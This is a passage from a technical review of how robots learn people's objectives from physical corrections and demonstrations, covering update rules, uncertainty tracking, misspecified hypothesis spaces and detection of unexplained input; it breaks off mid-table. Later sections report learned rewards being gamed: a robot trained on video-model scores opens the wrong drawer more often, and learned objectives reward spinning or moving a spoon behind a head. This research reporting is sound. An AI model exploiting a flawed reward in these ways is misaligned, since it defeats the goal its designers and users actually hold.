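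Losey and colleagues tested in simulation how much the shortcuts matter. They used a point moving in a plane and one unknown weight with two possible values, which was simple enough for another robot to keep exact probabilities. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's behaviour is than the best behaviour, judged by the person's own objective. When the simulated person pushed as the model assumes, the exact robot had a normalised regret of 0.55, against 0.62 for the fast rule. They call the difference negligible compared with the gap to impedance control. That is fair for this case, but it is little evidence about an arm with several unknown weights, for which the exact comparison takes too much computation to run. Both robots also acted as if theta would soon be known, so the simulation doesn't measure how much that shortcut worsens performance.

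A second simulation compared a robot that learned from corrections with one that only bent its planned path. The simulated person wanted the cup to go around the laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot accumulated local bends in its path, and the person had to correct it more often and with more effort.

### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the method with ten participants, who worked with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The robot started each of three tasks with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup in one, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Every participant did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control alone. The researchers couldn't know anyone's private preferences, so they showed participants the desired path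 and asked them to make the robot follow it with as little pushing as possible.

With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path had a lower cost under the true objective. For all three measures, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was below 0.0001. Bajcsy and colleagues report that, on a seven-point scale, people gave the learning robot an average rating of 5.1 for how well it understood them, and the other robot 1.7. For how well the robots collaborated, the averages were 4.8 and 1.8.

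Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response at 4.7 with learning and 4.9 without, a difference well within chance. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. Under impedance control, the robot reacts like a spring, which is easy to understand even if it is annoying. A robot that replans its whole path after a push can change parts of its motion that are nowhere near the person's hand, and the person isn't told which weight has changed or by how much. A second attempt at a task also went slightly better with impedance control but no better with the learning robot, which may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to.

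It is unsurprising that the learning robot did better than the one that could not learn, because participants had to hold the non-learning, impedance-controlled arm off its wrong path for most of the 15 seconds a task took. The more useful result is that the learning rule worked with real pushes, despite the guessed trajectory and the other approximations. Still, the tasks were easy for it. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and each task involved just two features, path speed and the one that mattered. The robot had only one weight to learn, so a clumsy push could change that weight too much or too little, but could not change the weight of a wrong feature.

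### Pushes that change more than the person meant

With more features, a push usually changes several at once. It is hard to lower the hand of a seven-jointed arm without also turning it a little. Suppose the robot now has a weight for height and a weight for tilt. It has already learned that tilting the coffee is bad but not that height matters, so theta is (0, 0.5). When the person pushes the cup down, the height feature falls from 0.7 to 0.4 as before, but the cup also tips slightly, raising the tilt feature from 0.1 to 0.2.

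With alpha at 1, the update rule gives

(0, 0.5) − (−0.3, 0.1) = (0.3, 0.4)

The robot has correctly learned that height matters. It has also wrongly learned that tilting matters less than it had estimated, which is unintended learning because the person never meant to teach it that. The person may now see the robot tilt the cup more and have to correct that too, and the second correction can easily change the height.

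The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reprints the abstract of *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, a paper on this problem by the same research group. According to the abstract, real users do not give ideal corrections that isolate exactly what was wrong. So the robot assumes that each push was about one feature, decides which one, and changes only that feature's weight.

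To decide, the robot could compute how the features of its best path would change if only the height weight changed, and then if only the tilt weight did. It would attribute the push to the weight whose effect on the features best matched the direction of the push. Losey and colleagues describe this method but found those changes too slow to compute during a push. They assume instead that changing one weight mainly changes that weight's own feature, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example this is height, and the new weights are (0.3, 0.5).

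The restriction applies separately at each moment, so a person can still teach several things during a task. But the robot has to compare changes in different kinds of quantities. If the designer had measured tilt in units a quarter as large, the same push would have changed height by 0.3 and tilt by 0.4, and the robot would have ignored the height. Losey and colleagues scale all features to have the same sensitivity, which helps but requires the designer to know how much each feature typically varies.

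The rule can also select a feature the person changed by accident. Suppose the person wants to straighten a tilted cup and lifts the arm while doing it, so that tilt falls by 0.2 and height rises by 0.3. A robot that updates every feature learns something right about tilt and something wrong about height, while one that updates only the most changed feature learns just the wrong thing about height. The restriction helps only if people's accidental changes tend to be smaller than their intended ones.

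Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a robot to carry a cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body while correcting it. The robot had one weight for the cup's distance from the table and another for its distance from the person's body. When the robot updated both weights at once, the person had to correct it during 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned about distance from the body. This fell to 3.56 time steps when the robot updated one weight at a time. The two methods behaved the same when the simulated person made no mistakes.

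The researchers then asked twelve people to use both versions on the real arm. In the easier task only the cup's height was wrong, while in the harder one the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle. Participants knew which version they were working with and how it used their pushes, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

The restriction clearly helped on the harder task. The robot's final weights were closer to the true ones, and the path it would have planned from them was better for both height and angle. Results were mixed on the easier task. The restriction protected the angle, which had been right from the start, but the final distance to the table was significantly worse than when the robot updated everything (p below 0.001). Losey and colleagues don't settle why. One likely reason is that some downward pushes turned the cup more than they lowered it, at least in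 the robot's units. The robot would then have discarded the evidence about height that the person was trying to give.

In both tasks the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction. People also thought it was better at learning what they meant and said they had less to undo. But they didn't spend less time or use less force correcting it, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. The benefit was mostly in the weights the robot had at the end, which matters if it will use them again. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), the researchers' own account, lists how and when to carry a learned objective over to new tasks as an open question.

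Choosing one feature to update is a crude way to deal with clumsy pushes. The robot could instead scale the whole update by its confidence that its features explain the push, or someone could edit the scene so that only one feature differs. Other researchers have kept the basic update and changed other parts of the method.

### Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give the example of a laptop close to the edge of a table. When a person pushes the robot's arm away from the laptop, the arm also moves away from the table, so the robot learns to avoid both, even though the person may not mind it carrying coffee over the table. A robot with only a single estimate of the person's preferences can't tell that it has good evidence about one and poor evidence about the other.

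They replace alpha with a Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track a quantity they can only measure with noise. It keeps a variance for each weight as well as an estimate. For a single weight, and assuming that the person's preferences stay constant, the formulas are

gain = variance × H / (variance × H² + N)

new variance = variance × (1 − gain × H)

The gain replaces alpha in the update. N is the variance of the noise in people's corrections, and H is how much the feature would fall on the robot's best path if its weight went up by one. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1 and N is 0.25. The planned path runs right past the laptop, so H is 1 for the laptop, but it hardly touches the table, so H is 0.1 there. One correction reduces the variance of the laptop weight to 0.2, but that of the table weight only to 0.96.

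While the person is still teaching, the robot can use these variances to choose the starting position, or the layout of a virtual scene, that would reduce its uncertainty most. It would avoid layouts with the laptop in a far corner, which are as uninformative for corrections as for demonstrations. Once the person has left, the robot can use the variances to plan cautiously, by considering weights one standard deviation above and below its estimates and preparing for the worst of them. In the example, it would stay off the table until somebody told it otherwise.

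In simulations with 48 layouts, the filter learned faster than the plain rule. Choosing the layouts helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight but not the other. The filter assumes that people aim for their ideal path and miss it by random noise, but the simulated users instead moved only the worst point of the path. It is encouraging that the filter still worked, though no real people took part.

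The formula for the new variance doesn't include the correction itself. Losey and O'Malley use this to let the robot compute how much it will learn from a layout before the person makes a correction. It is also a limitation, because a push that makes no sense under any weights reduces the robot's uncertainty as much as a clear one.

### Corrections that belong together

The methods described so far treat each push as separate evidence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a case where this goes badly wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on the table. The person wants them to take the bag somewhere else without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm inevitably deforms the bag, and its shape is restored only when the second arm is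 moved the same way. A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the person doesn't mind what happens to the bag.

Li and her co-authors score the whole sequence instead. Each push bends the path left by the previous one, and the cost of K pushes is

sum over pushes k of: decay^(K − k) × C(path after push k) + gamma × (force of push k)²

The decay factor makes earlier paths count for less than later ones, and gamma sets how much the person's effort matters. The paths in between still count because people don't usually damage the groceries on the way to a better result. The Boltzmann model then turns this cost into a probability for the sequence.

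Here too the robot has to compare the person's choice with what else they could have done. For each theta, it looks for the best sequence of K pushes a person with those weights could have given. The closer the actual pushes come to that sequence, the more probable that theta becomes. The search is slow because the program has to choose when and how to push, so the researchers run it in advance for a limited set of candidate objectives and store the results. During the task, the robot only has to score the person's actual pushes.

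Nine people tried this five times each with two real robot arms and a grocery bag. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates. It was right 82.2% of the time when it considered the pushes as a sequence, 53.3% when it considered only the final path, and 31.1% when it treated each push separately. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so treating pushes separately was no better than guessing in this task.

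The bag is an extreme case. In an online experiment by Li and colleagues, 15 people corrected simulated robots with the arrow keys. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, because people could fix nearly everything that was wrong. With two robots that had to keep a fixed distance apart, the final path was much less informative. A person correcting a single coffee-carrying arm falls between these cases. They may well lower the cup with one push and straighten it with a second, and the robot can infer from the second push that the first tilted the cup by accident.

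### Shaping the rule in advance

Even a push in the right direction can make the estimate worse if the robot reacts too strongly. The robot in the earlier example starts with weights (0, 0.5). If the person's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the robot's error is 0.5, all of it in the height weight. The push that also tipped the cup moved the weights to (0.3, 0.4), which reduces the error to about 0.22 even though the second weight became less accurate. With alpha at 4 instead of 1, the same push would move the weights to (1.2, 0.1), and the error would grow to about 0.81. Pushing much too hard has a similar effect.

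Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, turn this into a general condition. The error shrinks whenever

(length of the step)² < 2 × (error · step)

where the step is the whole change in the weights. It has to point roughly towards the true weights and must not overshoot them too far. For any learning rule, some pushes meet this condition and others don't. Instead of asking people to push better, Mehta and her co-authors change the rule so that more pushes meet it.

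They add a correction, computed by a small neural network, to the ordinary update. They train the network on simulated people before any real person touches the robot. A program draws a set of true weights from the designer's prior over what people are likely to want, works out the ideal push for teaching those weights, and adds random error. Training then adjusts the network so that the condition holds for as many of these imperfect pushes as possible. In their laptop example, two similar pushes can teach the robot opposite lessons under the ordinary rule. With the network, all the pushes in one broad region teach the robot to avoid the laptop, and those in the opposite region teach it to ignore the laptop.

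Twelve people then corrected a real arm as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They used StROL, the one-at-a-time rule, and a rule that ignores pushes its features can't explain. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the arm, and the learned behaviour was closer to the intended one. With the other two methods, some people corrected the robot for a long time without much success, and some gave up after a few pushes.

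The improvement depends on the designer having a good idea of what people want. When Mehta and colleagues gave their simulated arm a wrong prior, the method did no better than the rules it was meant to improve on. One of the three tasks in the user study was also outside the prior, and the method still did well there, so the dependence isn't absolute. Giving the network more influence would increase the dependence. If its contribution were large enough, every push would move the estimate towards one of the objectives the designer expected, and a person who wanted something else could not teach it to the robot. In their experiments, Mehta and colleagues therefore never let the network's contribution be larger than the ordinary update.

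## What does the robot learn when what the person cares about is missing from its hypotheses?

The coffee examples so far mostly gave the robot the features it needed. Now suppose the person cares only about keeping hot coffee away from their body, not about the laptop or the length of the path. They sit at one side of the table. Path A still goes straight over the laptop, path B goes around it on the side away from the person, and path C swings wide on the person's side, right past their chair. The person demonstrates B every time because it stays farthest from them. The robot measures only the path's length and its closeness to the laptop, and its only hypotheses are "short" and "laptop".

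This is misspecification of the hypothesis space: the person's objective is not among the ones the robot can consider. (A wrong model of how people act on their objectives is a separate problem.)

### Five demonstrations and a confident mistake

Each demonstration of B has a probability of 0.58 under "laptop" and 0.18 under "short", so it multiplies the odds in favour of "laptop" by about 3.2. After five demonstrations the odds are about 355 to 1, and the robot gives "laptop" a probability of 99.7%.

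The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the available hypotheses to add up to one, so only the ratio between the likelihoods matters. Five demonstrations of B in a row have a probability of about 7% under "laptop" and 0.02% under "short". If both numbers were a million times smaller, the robot would still be 99.7% confident in "laptop". Bobu and colleagues raise this objection even against methods that track uncertainty, because those methods consider which hypothesis might be correct but not whether any of them is.

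Somebody now moves the laptop a little further from the person, so that it lies between paths A and B, close to both.

| Path | Length | Laptop proximity before | Laptop proximity after | Cost under "laptop" after | Distance from the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.16 | 60 cm |
| B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.34 | 90 cm |
| C | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.08 | 20 cm |

The robot takes path C and carries the coffee right past the person. Before the first demonstration, with both hypotheses equally likely, it would have planned with the average of their weights and taken path A in this layout. Two demonstrations are enough to switch it to C, so the person's teaching has made the robot worse at the only thing they were trying to teach.

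Suppose the person reacts by demonstrating B again in the new layout. This has a probability of 14% under "laptop" and 18% under "short". Both hypotheses fit the demonstration poorly, and the probabilities are so close that the odds in favor of "laptop" only drop from 355 to 1 to about 277 to 1. It would take 24 such demonstrations to bring the odds back to even, and more would make the robot confident in "short", which is also wrong.

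### Where the probability ends up

Statisticians have studied this situation since the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with enough data, and under certain conditions, the posterior (the probabilities after seeing the data) becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that it concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, and worked out how fast. This divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts what really happens:

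D = sum over all options of: p(option) × ln(p(option) / q(option))

Here p is how often the person chooses an option, and q is that option's probability under the hypothesis. D is zero if p and q are equal for every option, and positive otherwise. Because our person always chooses B, D is ln(1 / q(B)), which is 0.54 for "laptop" and 1.72 for "short".

The difference in divergence is about 1.17, so each demonstration multiplies the odds by exp(1.17), or about 3.2. After n demonstrations the odds are exp(1.17 × n). Even a tiny difference in divergence leads to near certainty after enough demonstrations. The better hypothesis still diverges from the truth by 0.54, but this has no effect on the odds.

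Adding hypotheses between and around these two would not help much. If the robot considered every pair of weights of length one, with beta still at 5, the posterior would concentrate around (0.68, 0.73). Those weights give B a probability of 59%, barely more than "laptop" does.

The theorem requires that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and that the model is not too complex. There may also be more than one closest hypothesis, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges. In a simple case, a person chooses A half the time and B half the time, for reasons the robot can't measure. One of the robot's two hypotheses gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, and the other gives the reverse. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds between them by four in one direction or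 the other. After 100 demonstrations, the robot will more likely than not favour one hypothesis by over 4,000 to 1, and which one it favours is random.

In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point, and found that it generally does so for exponential models. The Boltzmann model with a weighted sum of features is an exponential model if the weight vector can have any magnitude. So the usual kind of robot will mostly settle on one answer, even if that answer is wrong.

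A misspecified model can still get right what we want to learn from it. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian method for fitting a curve to data can find the right curve even if it assumes the wrong distribution for the measurement errors. But the hypothesis closest to the truth in their sense is the one that best predicts the person's behavior in the scenes where the robot observed it. That hypothesis may be far from what the person cares about, and whether this does harm depends on how the missing feature relates to the ones the robot has.

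### Correlated, unrelated or in conflict

In the five demonstrations, the missing feature was correlated with a known one. The path that stayed away from the person also did well on path length and on avoiding the laptop. A correlation like this can be useful as long as it holds. If the person always sits working at the laptop, a robot that avoids the laptop will also keep coffee away from the person, and people may never notice that it has learned the wrong thing.

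*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from camera images in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and its actions then go wrong when somebody moves the bowl. The known feature can also be a special case of what the person cares about. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop because they want to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. The robot may learn only to avoid laptops, and would then not avoid carrying coffee over a phone.

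Pushes can mislead the robot in the same way. If the person pushes the arm away from their body and this happens to move it further from the laptop, the update rule raises the laptop's weight. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) found that a robot whose hypothesis space isn't rich enough changes its objective in ways the person did not intend.

With a fixed beta, a missing feature can make the robot confident in a wrong hypothesis even if that feature is unrelated to all the known ones. Suppose the person only wants to keep the cup out of direct sunlight, which falls on different paths at different times of day, and uses each of the three paths twice over six demonstrations. Each demonstration of A multiplies the odds for "laptop" by 0.16, each of B by 3.2, and each of C by 19.6. After all six, the robot favours "laptop" by 104 to 1.

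This happens because "laptop" gives the three paths more even probabilities than "short" does, so its predictions are less wrong for a person whose choices look random. A robot that could also lower its estimate of beta could do better by treating the choices as random and learning almost nothing about the weights.

When the missing feature conflicts with a known one, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion about something it measures accurately. Suppose the person does mind about the laptop, but two guests sit at the table, one beside path B and one beside path C. Spilling coffee on a guest would be worse than spilling it on the laptop, so the person demonstrates A. After three demonstrations, the robot favours "short" by about 240 to 1, so it carries the coffee over the laptop even after the guests have gone home.

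### Why ordinary uncertainty is different

A robot can recover from misleading demonstrations if its hypotheses include the right one, even if it doesn't yet know which one that is. Suppose the robot had started with a third hypothesis, "body", which had a prior of only 1% and gave B a probability of 95% in both layouts. After the five original demonstrations, "laptop" would still have been ahead of "body" by about 4 to 1. Two demonstrations of B in the new layout would then have raised the probability of "body" to 91%. Without that hypothesis, the same two demonstrations leave the robot over 99% sure of "laptop".

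Cautious planning doesn't make up for the missing hypothesis. Losey and O'Malley's robot is cautious about weights it is unsure of, but without a feature for distance from the body, it has no weight for that distance to be unsure of. The variances of its weights for length and the laptop also shrink as the person keeps correcting it, so it becomes less cautious while it is still wrong.

### Would a richer model solve the problem?

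The calculation with "body" is also the best argument for giving the robot more hypotheses, because even a small prior probability on the right one was enough. A designer could list many more features, or use a neural network that learns its own features from raw measurements.

One difficulty is that a flexible model can overfit, or fit coincidences in its data. With 20 features and five demonstrations, the robot can explain the person's behaviour perfectly in many ways, including some in which the person likes the cup to pass near the window. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot that keeps rebuilding its hypothesis space to suit the data can overfit to its most recent data.

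More features also give the robot more things that are only correlated with what the person wants. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes the simplest case, in which the objective depends on only one of two features, but they are highly correlated in the training data, so the model learns to rely on both. Researchers call such mistakes causal confusion. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, an agent walks to a goal with a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, though the agent could make the water still by stopping anywhere.

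In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem in learned objectives. Instead of demonstrations or corrections, they used comparisons, where the teacher says which of two trajectories is better. They modelled the teacher's choices with the Boltzmann model, applied to two options. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true objective, and generated good and bad trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour. A program compared all pairs of 324 trajectories according to the true objective, which gave 52,326 comparisons without any human error.

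They trained a small neural network on these comparisons and tested it on pairs left out of training. Then they trained one policy on the learned objective and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned objective | Success with the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

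The learned objectives scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so a poor search for a policy can't explain the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth rather than a smaller distance. The two measures rank positions the same way in front of the face, but under the signed difference, moving the spoon behind the person's head scores higher than feeding them. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with good performance in the training data, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

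These networks had all the information they needed. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the network. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true objective succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot needed the missing information only to learn the objective.

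More data and larger networks did help on some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Larger networks also steadily improved feeding, but only with the largest dataset. On the reaching task, performance with that dataset first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. On a running task, the true objective depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. The learned objective for that task roughly agreed with the true one when the network was trained on 7,140 or more comparisons. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance improved drastically when the researchers added one feature recording whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

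The networks in that study were tiny by today's standards, but Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their simulated teacher always preferred that the robot pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. When they swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. For a model that worked from images, it fell from 83% to 17%, so the model mostly chose the wrong cube. Training on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised the 54% only to 60%. When the teacher also gave the reason, that the cube was larger, accuracy rose to 82%. Doubling the number of comparisons then raised it to 91%, while methods that ignored the reason or used it only crudely improved only marginally with more data.

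Models that score a robot's performance from video have similar problems. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them against human judgements of real robots. The models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72 to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% for using tools. Guessing would get 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl despite instructions not to, and all three models still gave it high scores. Tian and colleagues attribute these problems to a shortage of data on failed attempts. Showing one of the models real videos of failures brought its rankings closer to people's.

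In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer using such scores, which came from a large video-based model called Robometer. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. On a real robot arm, the share of trials in which it opened the wrong drawer rose from 8% to 24%. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but higher than a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer still raised the robot's score considerably.

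Broad background knowledge helps a robot guess which of several correlated features matters. Amin and colleagues asked a language model to infer the purpose behind a few demonstrations, then judge which new objects were equivalent to the old ones for that purpose. This predicted the preferred trajectory 7% better than the next best method for keeping liquids away from water-sensitive objects, and 20% better for packing a bag or filling a drawer. The language model sometimes described the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and the method cannot abstain when its inference is uncertain.

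A richer model may also make it harder to notice that something is still missing. Bobu (2020) points out in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* that an expressive enough space may always contain some hypothesis that explains what the person did. A larger and more varied set of inputs makes it less likely that a single wrong hypothesis can explain them all, but how much input is enough remained an open question.

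## Can a robot tell when it does not understand a person's input?

The robot that saw five demonstrations of path B became 99.7% sure of "laptop", although the person only cared about keeping coffee away from their body. Once somebody had moved the laptop, neither hypothesis predicted the person well. Path B had a probability of 14% under "laptop" and 18% under "short", compared with 33% if the robot had assumed the person picks paths at random.

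Bobu and colleagues developed a method to detect this kind of failure. If a person's input is unlikely under every hypothesis, the hypothesis space is probably missing something. To measure this, the robot estimates beta from the input, whereas designers usually fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues call the estimate situational confidence and interpret it as how well the robot's hypotheses explain the input. The idea comes from research on predicting where pedestrians will walk, in which a robot lowers its confidence in its predictions when people move in ways that are unlikely under its model.

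### Estimating theta and beta together

The robot now keeps a probability for every pair of theta and beta, and updates all of them with Bayes' rule:

P(theta, beta given the input) ∝ P(input given theta, beta) × P(theta, beta)

For the three coffee paths, these are the probabilities of a demonstration of B:

| Beta | "Short", either layout | "Laptop", old layout | "Laptop", new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
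| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 34% | 38% | 29% |
| 5 | 18% | 58% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 94% | 0.5% |

A higher beta puts more probability on the optimal path, so the prediction does better if the person takes that path and very poorly if they don't. In the old layout, "laptop" does best with beta at 20. In the new layout, nothing does noticeably better than chance, and high values of beta do far worse.

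Suppose the robot starts with all eight combinations equally likely. Five demonstrations of B in the old layout raise the probability of "laptop" to 99%, most of it with beta at 20, so the robot is about as wrong as it was with a fixed beta. But three more demonstrations of B in the new layout lower the probability of "laptop" to 62% and leave 78% of the total probability on a beta of 0 or 1. With beta fixed at 5, the same three demonstrations would have left the robot over 99% sure of "laptop".

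A low beta under one theta means only that this theta explains the demonstrations poorly, so the robot raises a flag only if the most probable beta is below a threshold under every theta. After these eight demonstrations, the most probable beta is 1 under both hypotheses, so with a threshold of 2 the robot would raise the flag.

This comparison works only because Bobu and colleagues restrict theta to length one. Otherwise, a low beta could simply mean that the weights were large. Even so, no single value of beta counts as low for every task, so they suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

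For a real arm, the robot considers only a grid of possible values. Each of the three weights, for effort, height and the laptop, can be 0, 0.5 or 1 before scaling to length one, which leaves 19 different weight vectors. Beta can take nine values between 0.01 and 100. For each of the 171 pairs of weight vector and beta, the robot computes the probability of the demonstration by comparing it with 1,500 sampled trajectories, which represent everything else the person could have done. Speed hardly matters because the robot does this after the demonstration.

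Simulated demonstrations gave the expected results. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low, the robot assigned most of the probability to the right weights, with beta at the top of its range. The robot had no feature for keeping the cup away from the person's body, and after a perfect demonstration of that, it spread the probability almost evenly over all the weight vectors, at the lowest values of beta.

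### Four sets of demonstrations

Twelve people then practised moving a seven-jointed arm before guiding it by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to the table, past a laptop. Bobu and colleagues told them what to care about, so it was clear in each case whether the robot had the right feature.

In the first case, people kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot could measure the distance between them. For 10 of the 12 demonstrations, the robot found the right weights with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all twelve, its most probable beta was around 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations, but it was even more certain of the weights. It had learned that people cared about avoiding the laptop but were not very precise about it.

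In the second case, people kept the cup away from their own body, a distance the robot could not measure. No weight vector stood out, and confidence was low under all of them. Combining the twelve demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest values of beta. A robot with a fixed beta cannot represent this result, because its probabilities must either favour some theta or return to the prior by chance.

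In the third case, the instruction was the same but the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues call this a clear limitation of their method. The same thing happened in the coffee example before anybody moved the laptop, because the robot can't tell that a hypothesis is wrong when it predicts the person's behavior well.

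Other people in the third case took the shortest route that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot inferred nothing with confidence from those paths. With all twelve demonstrations combined, its confidence was again low, though still slightly higher for the laptop than for the other hypotheses. The variety between people helped here, and a robot would not get that variety from one person at home who always carries coffee the same way.

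In the last case, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but it summed the cup's distances from the table along the path, so the best path by that measure drops to the table immediately and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems more natural. After a single demonstration, the robot was uncertain among several weight vectors. From all twelve together, it inferred the right one with reasonably high confidence, because people's departures from the supposedly best path still had something in common.

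### Was there an easier way to push?

A robot that is learning from a push has to respond while the person's hand is still on the arm, so it can't go through a large set of thetas and betas. Bobu and colleagues had already found a way in 2018 to estimate beta for a push without knowing theta. The method assumes that people don't work harder than they need to.

Suppose the robot can measure the cup's height but not its distance from the person. The person pushes the arm away from their body, and the cup also sinks a little. If they had wanted the cup lower, they could have pushed straight down and got the same change in height with much less force. The extra force suggests that they wanted something else.

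To turn this into a formula, the researchers assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then chooses a push that changes them that way. In the 2020 version, a push u costs the person

theta · Phi(deformed path) + lambda × |u|²

where |u|² is the sum of the squared torques at the joints and lambda sets how much effort matters. All pushes that lead to the same features have the same first term, so it cancels out of the Boltzmann fraction:

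P(u given the features, beta) = exp(−beta × lambda × |u|²) / sum of exp(−beta × lambda × |u'|²) over all pushes u' with the same features

Theta has disappeared. The sum is still too hard to compute, so they use Laplace's method again, with the bell curve centred on u*, the push that gives the same features with the least effort. The curve gets narrower as beta grows, so its area shrinks. For an arm with k joints, taking the logarithm leaves

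ln P = −beta × lambda × (|u|² − |u*|²) + (k / 2) × ln(beta) + a constant

The first term favours a low beta if the person wasted a lot of effort, while the second always favours a higher one. They balance where the slope is zero, which gives

beta = k / (2 × lambda × (|u|² − |u*|²))

In an example with a seven-joint arm, lambda is 1 and the person's push has |u|² = 10. If they pushed almost straight down, the easiest push with the same effect might have |u*|² = 9, so beta is 7 / (2 × 1), or 3.5. If they pushed mostly sideways, |u*|² might be only 2, so beta is 7 / (2 × 8), or 0.44. A perfectly efficient push would make beta infinite, which a prior on beta prevents.

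Bobu and colleagues compute a separate beta for each known feature because people tend to change more than one by accident. Someone who pushes the cup down and also tilts it slightly may have lowered it efficiently but tilted it inefficiently. The one-feature-at-a-time rule attributes a push entirely to the feature that changed most, whereas separate betas let the robot judge each change by how efficiently the push produced it.

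To check whether the estimate separates the two kinds of push, the researchers asked another 12 people to correct an arm carrying a cup. Each time, people used one push to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves, or its angle. The arm didn't learn during the experiment. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what beta would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features, so they could treat the same push as explained when the robot knew the relevant feature and unexplained when it didn't.

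Beta was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017). It was close to 0 for unexplained pushes. For explained pushes, it was higher on average but varied widely because some people were better at pushing than others. Beta is therefore evidence of whether the robot has understood a push, but it isn't conclusive for any single push. Unexplained pushes also changed the known features by more than a negligible amount, so a robot that learned from all of them would have learned a good deal that people didn't mean to teach it.

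### Learning less from an unexplained push

The robot next uses beta to decide how much to learn. Bobu and colleagues fitted one curve to the betas from explained pushes and another to those from unexplained ones. For a new push, the robot initially treats the two possibilities as equally likely, then compares the heights of the two curves at the estimated beta to calculate the probability that the push is explained.

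It then scales the plain update rule by a number w between 0 and 1:

theta' = theta − alpha × w × (Phi(deformed) − Phi(planned))

w = G1 / (G1 + G0)

G1 is the probability that the push is explained, multiplied by exp(−theta' · change in features). The exponential measures how well the new weights account for the push. G0 is the probability that the push is unexplained, multiplied by the height of a bell curve centred on the features of the robot's own plan. The bell curve describes pushes that change the known features only by chance. Since theta' appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve for it numerically.

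In the earlier example, a push reduced the height feature by 0.3, and with alpha at 1 the height weight rose from 0 to 0.3. If the bell curve for a single feature is sqrt(nu / π) × exp(−nu × change²), and we set nu to 10, the same push has these effects:

| Probability that the push is explained | New height weight |
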